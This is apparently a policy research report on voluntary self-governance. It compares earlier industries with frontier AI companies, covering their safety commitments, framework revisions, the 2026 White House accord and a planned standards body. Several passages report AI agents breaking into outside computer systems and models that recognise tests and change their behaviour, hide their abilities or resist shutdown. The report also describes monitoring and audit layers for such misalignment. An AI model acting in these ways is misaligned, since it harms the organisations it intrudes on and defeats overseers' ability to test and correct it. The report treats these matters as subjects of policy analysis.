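Shops were at first equally likely to sell games and music to teenagers, but a decade later they were about five times as likely to sell them the music. Many large chains sold both, so differences in how careful shops were can't fully explain the gap. One likely reason is that the music industry's label warned parents about explicit lyrics without setting a minimum age, so a cashier had no clear rule to apply.

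Game publishers also had more to lose. The ratings board had no legal power, but Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo wouldn't allow an unrated game on their consoles, and most large retailers wouldn't stock one. When players discovered a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* in 2005, the board changed the game's rating to adults only. The big chains took it off their shelves, and the publisher had to account for about $25 million in returned copies.

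The FTC's tests were cheap and easy to understand, and the agency repeated them every few years, so both a chain and its critics could see whether the chain was improving. The privacy surveys had some of these qualities, but no company like Sony or Walmart could keep websites that violated the rules out of the market.

The FTC measured sales to teenagers, not harm, and researchers disagree about whether violent games do much harm. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent games to minors. It was unconvinced by the evidence of harm and cited the industry's good record. Courts had been striking down similar state laws for years, so the threat of law was weaker than it looked. It still seems to have been strong enough to get the system started, and console makers and retailers then had their own reasons to keep it going.

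The system has done worse with newer hazards. Many mobile games sell "loot boxes", which give the player a random prize, like a slot machine. The board introduced a label for them in 2020, but the researcher Leon Xiao reported in 2023 that 71% of popular games known to contain loot boxes carried no such label on Google's store. Thousands of small developers publish there, and no cashier checks the buyer's age. In 2022, Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $520 million to settle FTC charges that it had broken the children's privacy law and tricked players into buying things. The age ratings were not meant to address either problem.

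### Gene splicing and DNA orders

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that they might accidentally create a new disease. In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers to stop the riskiest experiments until they understood the dangers better. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met the following February at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk. For a moderately risky experiment, researchers might need a sealed cabinet and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

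The agreement became binding in 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, made the recommendations a condition of its grants. A laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding. When Martin Cline of the University of California tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without approval, the NIH took away some of his grants. The conditions didn't apply to private companies that took no federal money, although most of these companies said they would follow them.

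No known outbreak has come from this research, but that is weaker evidence for the rules than it seems. The experiments turned out to be less dangerous than the scientists had feared, and the NIH began to relax the rules within a few years. Still, Asilomar shows that researchers can stop promising work before anyone is hurt.

In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke found only six cases of self-governance that resembled AI development. The two most successful were Asilomar and Leo Szilard's campaign in 1939 and 1940 to keep nuclear research out of German hands, which worked once journals and the National Academy of Sciences agreed to hold back sensitive papers. Both fields were small, with famous scientists in support and journals that could refuse to publish. Even so, James Watson and other well-known biologists voted against the Asilomar recommendations. Loke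 quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks such an agreement would be far harder now because there are more researchers and stronger commercial pressures.

Companies that make DNA to order are more like AI developers, since they compete for customers. Researchers send them sequences online and receive the DNA by mail. In 2009, several of the largest companies agreed to check orders for dangerous sequences and verify buyers' identities. Loke reports that four companies then had 80% of the market and that large pharmaceutical customers pushed them to screen. The US health department's own guidance was weaker than the private standards.

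Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver sooner. The companies in the 2009 agreement had no way to stop such a competitor from selling. In a 2024 test, many suppliers failed to stop orders they should have caught.

Governments have since moved slowly to require screening. In April 2024, the White House published a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen. Like the Asilomar rules, it used grant conditions to reach people whom no statute covered. In May 2025, President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House called for enforcing the requirement instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a law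 on biotechnology. Fifteen years of voluntary screening probably made misuse harder, and it gave officials a working method to copy, but it left a gap that careful companies could not close by themselves.

### Self-driving cars

In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without applying for California's test permit, which cost $150. After the state cancelled the cars' registrations, Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, where the governor had promised to welcome the company and impose almost no rules.

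From 2017, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) relied on voluntary reports. It invited companies to publish an assessment covering twelve subjects, such as how a car would detect obstacles and what it would do if its software failed. NHTSA didn't grade the assessments that companies published.

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking when its own system was driving. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and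 the operator in this car was watching a television show on her phone.

Uber had not published a safety assessment before the crash. By late 2019, only 16 companies had done so, although California alone had given test permits to about 60. The board recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate the assessments. NHTSA didn't do this, but in June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving or face fines.

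The order soon proved useful. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. California officials said Cruise had also failed to show them video of the dragging, and on 24 October they suspended its permits to carry passengers without a driver.

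Cruise paid about $2 million in federal penalties for its false and incomplete reports. The suspension of its permit cost it far more because it stopped the business from operating. Cruise's chief executive resigned within a month, and General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the company, gave up on driverless taxis in December 2024. For a company worth billions, losing a permit is a stronger deterrent than a $2 million fine.

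Waymo, which Alphabet owns, kept its permits and has a very good safety record. Its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Waymo calculates that they had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Outsiders can check much of this because crash reports are compulsory and public. Deaths are still too rare to compare with confidence, because at the US rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only one or two fatal crashes over that distance.

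Waymo's cars also make mistakes that few careful drivers would. In 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded at least 19 cases of the cars illegally passing a stopped school bus, some after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 cars that December.

Uber was reckless and Waymo was careful under the same voluntary federal system, so the system doesn't account for the difference. Waymo was presumably careful for its own reasons, such as patient funding and a parent company with a reputation to protect. The system did nothing to make Uber behave like Waymo, and it gave the public no reliable way to tell the two apart before somebody died.

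### Comparing the industries

The table covers these cases and those from nuclear power, aviation, chemicals and finance. Its judgments are rough, and another writer might change several of them.

| Case | Number of companies | Visibility of harm | Power to exclude a violator | Threat of law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Dozens | High | Insurer, backed by the regulator | Strong | Large improvement in safety |
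| Airline safety reporting | Dozens of large airlines | High for crashes, low for near misses | Federal regulator | Strong | Far fewer deaths, with some warnings ignored |
| Boeing's checks on its own aircraft | Two main manufacturers | Low until a crash | Federal regulator, which relied on Boeing | Strong on paper | Two crashes and a stricter law |
| Chemicals | Hundreds | High for explosions, low for emissions | Trade association, which did not use it | Moderate | Probably fewer accidents, no cut in pollution |
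| Stockbrokers | Thousands | Moderate | Self-regulator under a federal agency | Strong | Many known offenders still employed |
| Credit ratings | Three main agencies | Low until 2008 | Almost none in practice | Weak | Inflated ratings and a financial crisis |
| Online privacy | Many thousands | Low | None | Strong in 2000, weak from 2001 | Low compliance, then state laws |
| Disinformation | A few large platforms | Moderate | None | Growing | Weaker promises, then binding law |
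| Video games | Three console makers, many publishers | High, because shops were easy to test | Console makers and retailers | Strong at first | Sales to teenagers fell from 85% to 13% |
| Gene splicing | A small academic field | Low | Main research funder | Strong | Rules became funding conditions |
| DNA orders | Four companies with most of the market | Low | None | Moderate | Partial screening, then first official rules |
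| Self-driving cars | Dozens testing, few carrying passengers | High | State permit offices | Weak, then strong | Compulsory crash reports |
| Frontier AI | About ten | Mixed | No private body; governments in some cases | Strong but uncertain | Not yet settled |

Having few companies in an industry seems to help self-governance, but it isn't enough. There were only three main credit rating agencies and a few large social networks, and both groups governed themselves badly. The successes in the table mostly had someone able and willing to shut violators out of the business. In nuclear power this was an insurer, in video games the console makers and shops, and in gene splicing the agency that funded the research. The stockbrokers show that the power to exclude violators doesn't always solve the problem.

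Michael Cusumano, Annabelle Gawer and David Yoffie reached a similar view in a 2021 paper, which Reicin cites in *Industry Self-Regulation*. They think self-regulation works best in a small group of similar companies that depend on each other, and that combining it with a credible threat of government rules may give the best results. Reicin runs an organization that provides self-regulation to industries, and even he lists referral to the government as an effective way to deal with companies that don't comply. Loke also found that the threat of regulation encouraged companies and scientists to act. But Loke mostly studied what gets self-governance started, which is different from what makes it work. For example, the chemical industry started its program for much the same reasons as the nuclear industry but got much less from it.

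All such comparisons have a selection problem, because serious failures of self-governance attract investigations, legislative hearings and research, while successes often go unreported. Suppose self-governance works in 50 industries out of 100, and we hear about 80% of the failures but only 20% of the successes. We would know of 40 failures and 10 successes, and wrongly conclude that it fails four times out of five. The FTC's privacy surveys and the Commission's assessment of the disinformation code both come from officials who were deciding whether to ask for a law.

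The table is also biased in the other direction, because trade associations advertise their successes and an industry whose product was never very dangerous can look well governed, as may be partly true of gene splicing and video games. With biases in both directions, the table is better evidence of how self-governance fails than of how often it fails. It also can't show how much the threat of a law contributed, because companies seldom organize themselves until somebody threatens them with one, and the table has almost no cases without a threat.

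Frontier AI has about as few companies as the industries where self-governance was more successful, so these companies could reach an agreement. But startups that build products on other companies' models are as numerous as early websites were, and they are unlikely to all follow a voluntary code.

Some harms from AI are easier to see than others. A victim may notice that an AI agent has broken into a company's computers, and outsiders can test a released model much as the FTC tested shops, by asking it for something it should refuse. But outsiders cannot easily check how a laboratory tests or uses a model before releasing it, so in that respect frontier AI is closer to the credit rating agencies than to video games.

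AI has no private gatekeeper that excludes careless developers. Cloud companies, chip suppliers and insurers could perhaps become one, but the first two make more money when developers train more. The US government has shown that it can act as a gatekeeper. Claims Journal reported in July that export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily in June, and that OpenAI had made significant changes to another model at the government's request. Both companies called the government's actions excessive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then helped to develop a plan for a standing regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because the companies had complained that the government was acting case by case. If developers could not opt out, such a regulator would have the power to exclude careless companies, which the disinformation code and the DNA companies lacked.

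The threat of law is stronger for AI than it was for most of these industries at the same stage. Europe's AI Act is in force, and the Digital Services Act began to cover ChatGPT in August 2026, when the Commission designated it as a very large search engine. In the United States, several states have acted and Congress has three main bills before it. Developers who want to avoid a federal law may remember that a majority of the FTC asked for online privacy legislation in May 2000, and that the agency had dropped the idea by October 2001.

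## How AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

Sixteen AI companies made the same eight promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2024, their own publications showed that they were doing about half of what they had promised. The largest developers have since rewritten their safety policies several times. In September 2026, six companies made new promises to President Trump.

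### The promises of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had negotiated with them. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. They agreed to:

- attack their own models before release to find dangers, and let outsiders try too
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
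- protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let a thief run a copy of it
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognize AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and can't do
- study AI's risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change

The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The White House didn't set up any way to check whether the companies were keeping them.

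In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies on the eight commitments, which they divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. The commitment on weight security, for example, had three indicators: whether the company had cybersecurity for its model weights, had a program to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it. A company got a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored each company. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

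The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed last, got 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. The forum may have helped its members, but they are also among the largest developers and have the most staff to write reports.

The average is a little high because eight of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, yet got full marks for helping people recognize such material. Without those points, the average would be about 50%.

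Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each met two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic had described a program to detect insider threats. The low scores are worrying because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. But a company may have good reasons not to tell the public how it protects its weights.

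A zero in the study means the researchers found no published evidence, so a company that kept a promise without publicizing it would get the same score as one that broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The scores could also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a helpful step even if it did something contradictory elsewhere. The study also can't show how much the companies would have done without the commitments. For example, all sixteen reported their models' capabilities, but doing so also helps advertise the models.

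A company's publications reveal little about how it treats its safety staff. One of the five points OpenAI missed was for empowering its trust and safety teams. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Wang and colleagues couldn't have found such warnings because they used only what companies had chosen to publish.

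In July 2023, OpenAI made another promise that was easier to measure. Over the next four years, it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. This is one of the clearest cases of an AI company failing to keep an expensive commitment, although the evidence comes from anonymous former staff and others who knew the team.

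### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, assesses companies more broadly. For the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, it gathered evidence on eight companies under 35 indicators and sent each company a questionnaire. A panel of independent experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas:

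- assessing risks
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, which includes plans for controlling AI smarter than people
- governance and accountability
- sharing information

Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies (xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) got grades in the D range. No company got above a D for existential safety.

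A year earlier, Anthropic had received a C and the other two leaders a D+. Some of the improvement is probably real, since companies published more in 2025, but the institute had also changed its indicators.

The grades depend on what the experts think a company should do. Nobody has shown how to control an AI much smarter than people, so a D for existential safety could mean that a company has neglected the problem or that the problem is unsolved. A company might reasonably reply that it can't publish a convincing plan yet. The obvious answer is that it should then build such an AI more slowly, but that is a policy judgment.

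OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead both rankings. The rankings only partly confirm each other, because companies score higher on both by publishing more, and these three publish a great deal.

### Changes to safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. METR had counted twelve published frameworks by the end of 2025. The table shows some of the main revisions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made to theirs.

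| Developer and date | What became stronger | What became weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Clearer links between a dangerous capability and the protections it requires | Up to six months between full rounds of tests, instead of three |
| Google, February 2025 | Recommended security levels for each dangerous capability; a plan for deceptive models | Adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same |
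| OpenAI, April 2025 | New research categories, such as models that hide their abilities | Persuasion no longer a tracked risk; requirements may loosen if a rival's do |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Little | Security standard no longer covers some insiders |
| Google, September 2025 | Covers manipulation of people and models that resist shutdown | Little |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases | No general promise to stop if protections fall behind |

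Anthropic's change in February 2026 was the most important. Its first framework, from September 2023, committed it to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. The 2026 version promises a delay only in narrower circumstances, roughly when Anthropic believes it is ahead of its competitors and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time that promising to stop on its own made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly.

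That reason fits the race models in economics, in which only a team with a comfortable lead can be careful without falling behind. A company that simply wanted to keep selling would also give that reason. Either way, the promise protected the public less than it seemed to in 2023, because Anthropic withdrew it as it became more likely to matter.

Some of Anthropic's other changes were less serious. It lengthened the interval between tests, partly to avoid rushed work, and admitted finishing one earlier round three days late. The change to its security standard in May 2025 looks worse, because it came eight days before the company first put the standard into force. The revised standard no longer required Anthropic to stop certain employees who could get access to systems that handle the weights. A company that discovers it can't meet a standard should probably say so, but when it changes the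 standard, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or excusing a failure.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework because it thought other rules were better suited to the problem, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. It said it would loosen its requirements in response to a rival only after confirming that the risks had changed, and that it would announce the decision publicly. These conditions make this policy less alarming, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them.

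Google mostly strengthened its written framework, but it was slow to publish its test results. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. That August, sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honoring them, and they disagreed partly over whether an "experimental" version that anyone can use counts as a release.

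Developers have also done some things that cost them money. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release and limited it to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. According to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026), the company widened access in July, after the federal government approved. Customers would presumably have paid for the model in the meantime. So companies do sometimes hold a product back, but the record also supports the claim that they drop or rewrite some promises when rivals make them expensive to keep.

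California's SB 53 makes it harder for large developers to revise their frameworks quietly. A developer that makes a significant change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also follow its published framework, but the law doesn't prevent it from weakening that framework.

### METR's review of Anthropic

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against the company's intentions. METR's best guess was that this was correct.

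METR reached the conclusion mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good aims. A company can improve its safeguards as its models become more capable, but the protection that comes from the models' limited capabilities shrinks.

METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", in which a model has aims its developer didn't intend. It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which makes a finding of low risk less reassuring.

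Anthropic showed METR examples that it withheld from the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for giving outside reviewers confidential access. However, Anthropic still chose what to show METR. METR also reviewed only the section about misaligned models, so its conclusion doesn't cover, for example, a terrorist who asks a model for help.

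A few other developers have given METR access. Gadinis mentions that METR had access to unreleased models at four laboratories for a month in the spring of 2026. But Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure becomes less useful as AI systems become more capable, because some models now recognize tests and change their behavior. Even an auditor with all of a model's logs and weights could therefore be wrong about what it would do outside a test.

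Anthropic deserves some credit for letting an outside reviewer publish harsh criticism of its work, since few of its competitors have done anything comparable. A ranking based only on bad findings would put companies at a disadvantage for allowing such reviews.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Six companies made new promises to President Trump after a series of incidents in which AI agents got into other organizations' computers. Their leaders and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord.

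The text is about a page long and calls for four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use. It watches for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and makes sure that models don't break into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
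4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The arrangement is sensible but limited, and banks and other large companies use a similar one. If each of the four layers independently missed 20% of serious problems, all four would miss only 0.16% of them. But if the auditor and the board rely on the same test results as the engineers, they will tend to miss the same problems, and the real figure could be close to 20%. The outside auditor is therefore most useful when it does some of its own testing, which the accord leaves each company to agree on with the auditor it hires. The audits of polluting factories in Gujarat show why that could be a problem.

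The board committee may also be less independent than it sounds. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg could replace directors who tried to delay an important model.

The accord sets no deadlines or penalties and doesn't require companies to publish what their auditors find. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also said it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models, even though the accord requires outside auditors. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

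The signatories disagree about how much they have achieved. Basu reports that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", and Zuckerberg used nearly the same words. But David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's view is consistent with the text, which states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Duball notes that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, however, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, though other questions remain open.

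The missing deadlines arrived two months later. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported, and met the six companies on 3 December. Stan sets out what they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an outside auditor |
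| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of independent directors to review compliance, if possible |

The last item is the weakest because the White House said that the companies "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Auditors also have no deadline to finish, so a company could meet every December deadline with a signed contract but no completed audit.

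Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them and allow the public to verify compliance. The accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments and suits its companies better. It concerns frontier models specifically, and by February 2027 outsiders should be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor and announced a timetable, but they will have no comparable way to find out whether the controls work. Wang and colleagues also suggested that companies publish a report on each commitment within six months. Such a provision would have been easy to add to the accord and would cost the six companies very little.

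### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a self-regulatory organization, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The three discussed such a body before Amodei publicly asked developers in September to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to start the organization by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

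The companies had first wanted a body under federal oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the White House drafted an executive order to create a partnership between government and industry, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. In a fuller account in Chinese, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李 also blames public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. These accounts all rely on anonymous sources, so the details could be wrong.

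The three companies had asked for government oversight and didn't get it, so it's not quite fair to accuse them of inventing the authority to avoid a regulator. They could still find they prefer the arrangement without government oversight.

According to 李, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should keep their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The organizers haven't decided whether the authority would test models itself. The Commerce Department's AI center already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubt it has the resources to do enough.

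They also haven't settled who would belong. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, though a more capable model could bring them in later. The authority would define which models are covered. A low threshold could burden smaller competitors with tests designed by their largest rivals, while a high one could miss dangerous models. Some people in the industry already worry that developers of open models will have little say in the standards.

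The bigger weakness is enforcement. Stan notes that reports of the plan don't describe any enforcement powers. Without them, a developer could leave the authority as easily as it can leave the Frontier Model Forum.

The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, raised five questions about such a body in July, when it still seemed likely to have a federal supervisor. In Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three former officials and policy experts ask about:

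- **Independence.** Who pays for the body, and can the industry gradually gain influence over its board? FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members, but public members can have conflicts of interest too.
- **National security.** How will it protect its findings? A body that sees every unreleased American model would be an excellent target for foreign spies, and some of its test results might be dangerous in themselves.
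- **Legitimacy.** Why would Brussels or Tokyo accept standards from an American body that American companies fund? And will it study the public's concerns, such as jobs and privacy, as well as those of companies and security agencies?
- **Access and talent.** Will it have a right to examine models, or will developers decide each time? And can it hire enough people who know how to test them?
- **Measurement.** How can it certify a model when tests soon become too easy, results are uncertain and a system can change after the test?

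Losing the federal supervisor makes several of these harder to answer. A private body can't give itself a legal right of access to a company that refuses, and it would need the government's help to handle classified findings. It would probably also face more suspicion abroad. Hassabis's original plan partly addressed access by having developers submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States, but only a government could impose that condition.

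The Council on Foreign Relations piece proposes separating the writing of safety standards, the building of shared testing tools and the evaluation of models. Companies could pay for the tools, but none of their money would go to the people who decide what counts as safe. This would protect independence better than adding a few public seats to the board. However, someone else would have to pay those people, and a government that couldn't agree on an executive order might not provide the money.

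The working group has considered some well-known people for senior roles. 李 mentions former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as a candidate to lead the body and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, as a possible scientific adviser. Some of the candidates had not yet been contacted. Respected leaders might make the body harder for its founders to ignore, but appointing Barnes could raise awkward questions if METR later reviewed the same companies.

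### Laws built on company practice

The best argument for voluntary frameworks is that they came before legislation. Anthropic and OpenAI both published frameworks in 2023, two years before California's SB 53 required large developers to have them. The legislators who wrote SB 53 could therefore require a kind of document that several companies already produced. The code of practice for general-purpose models that the European Commission published in July 2025 also calls for a safety framework from developers of the riskiest models.

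Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, goes further and thinks that Europe copied the companies' system "almost intact" in the AI Act. That overstates the connection, because the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before any of these developers had published a frontier safety framework, and much of it follows the EU's older product safety rules. His point is more convincing for the later rules on general-purpose models and for the American state laws.

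Gadinis also gives examples of companies governing themselves voluntarily. DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts before releasing AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 cases involving sensitive uses since 2019, and it once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. These examples show that companies have working procedures, but not how often the procedures stop something harmful, since he names only one refusal among the 1,900 cases.

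Gadinis accepts that nobody independent checks whether companies follow their procedures, but he doesn't want a new federal agency to do it. He argues that after the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can fire the head of almost any agency, so an AI regulator could become a political weapon. This is a serious objection to bills that would let officials block a model, but it applies less to a law that sets detailed requirements and lets courts enforce them.

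He would rather copy how accounting sets its standards. In 1973, accountants' professional bodies set up a committee to write international standards, and they ran it themselves for about 25 years. In 2001, it became a board of full-time members who gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

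The planned Standards Authority could develop in the same way. But as Gadinis explains, the accountants' committee reformed under pressure from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which refused to recognize its rules until it changed. When Illinois begins to require audits in 2028, it could similarly refuse to accept auditors certified by the authority unless the three founding companies have given up control of it.

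## How venture investors have treated risk in the companies they fund

Venture investors could hold AI companies to their safety promises by writing those promises into funding contracts, but there is little public evidence that any have. Investors check companies mainly for risks to their own money. They have missed many of even those risks, and they have less reason to look for dangers that affect only outsiders.

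### How funds choose and oversee companies

Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019), in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms in late 2015 and early 2016. The average firm looked at 200 companies a year and invested in four. In choosing investments, 95% of firms considered the management team important, and 47% ranked it first. Only 74% mentioned the product. Among investors in young companies, 31% didn't forecast cash flows, and investors who can't predict a startup's earnings have little basis for predicting what harm it might do.

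None of the selection factors in the results concerns harm to outsiders. This is only weak evidence that investors ignore such harm, because the researchers were studying how funds make money and may not have asked about it.

The investors said they spent 18 hours of a 55-hour week with companies they had already funded. An investor with eight companies would have a little over two hours a week for each. Most of the help was commercial, with 87% giving strategic guidance and 69% introducing customers. Funds can insist on contract terms they care about. The investors rarely compromised on price, board control or the right to be paid first, though they were flexible about dividends.

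### Why a fund may want more risk

In the standard theory, venture investors are monitors who sit on the board to make sure the founder works hard and doesn't spend the fund's money on perks. This protects the fund, and any protection for the public is incidental.

*Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) argues that venture funds increasingly neglect their traditional job of monitoring companies and instead push founders to take bigger risks. A founder usually has most of their wealth in one company and may prefer a safe, modest success, while a fund owns shares in many companies and needs one or two enormous successes.

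Preferred shares help make founders more willing to take risks. Suppose a fund pays $20 million for 40% of a startup and the founder owns the rest. A buyer offers $30 million. With ordinary shares, the founder would get $18 million. With preferred shares, the fund takes its $20 million first and the founder gets the remaining $10 million. The alternative is a reckless expansion with a 10% chance of making the company worth $600 million and a 90% chance of ruining it. The founder's average payoff from expanding is $36 million with either kind of share, so preferred shares make selling less attractive without changing the value of the gamble.

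A cautious founder might still take the $10 million. Broughman and Wansley think funds therefore offer an unspoken bargain, in which the founder takes the risk and the fund makes it easier to bear. The fund may buy some of the founder's shares early, promise not to replace the founder, or arrange a new job if the company fails. Customers, employees and the public also bear some of the risk, though they have no part in the bargain.

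The theory fits several trends. Founders keep control for longer, and the share of venture-backed companies that go public with extra votes for some shareholders has risen from below 10% to about 30%. But competition between funds for the best startups would produce similar trends, and Broughman and Wansley accept that it may be part of the explanation. They support their model with examples but don't test whether companies with lenient investors harm more people.

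*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes startups, such as Uber and Airbnb, that take a legal risk because their business plans depend on changing a law. These companies operate in legal gray areas or break the law, try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators act, and mobilize their customers to support them politically. Uber used its app to direct riders to petitions.

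Venture funds treat legal risk much like any other risky bet. A fund loses its investment if the government bans the product and may make a very large return if the law changes. In an interview for The Regulatory Review's *On Startups and Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2023), Pollman said that startups and their investors may accept this uncertainty when the business opportunity is large enough.

These tactics can benefit the public when they target laws that mostly protect existing businesses. Pollman and Barry give restrictive zoning and occupational licensing as examples. But the same tactics work against rules that prevent accidents. Uber didn't apply for California's permit to test self-driving cars, and one of its test cars later killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

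### The 2023 pledge

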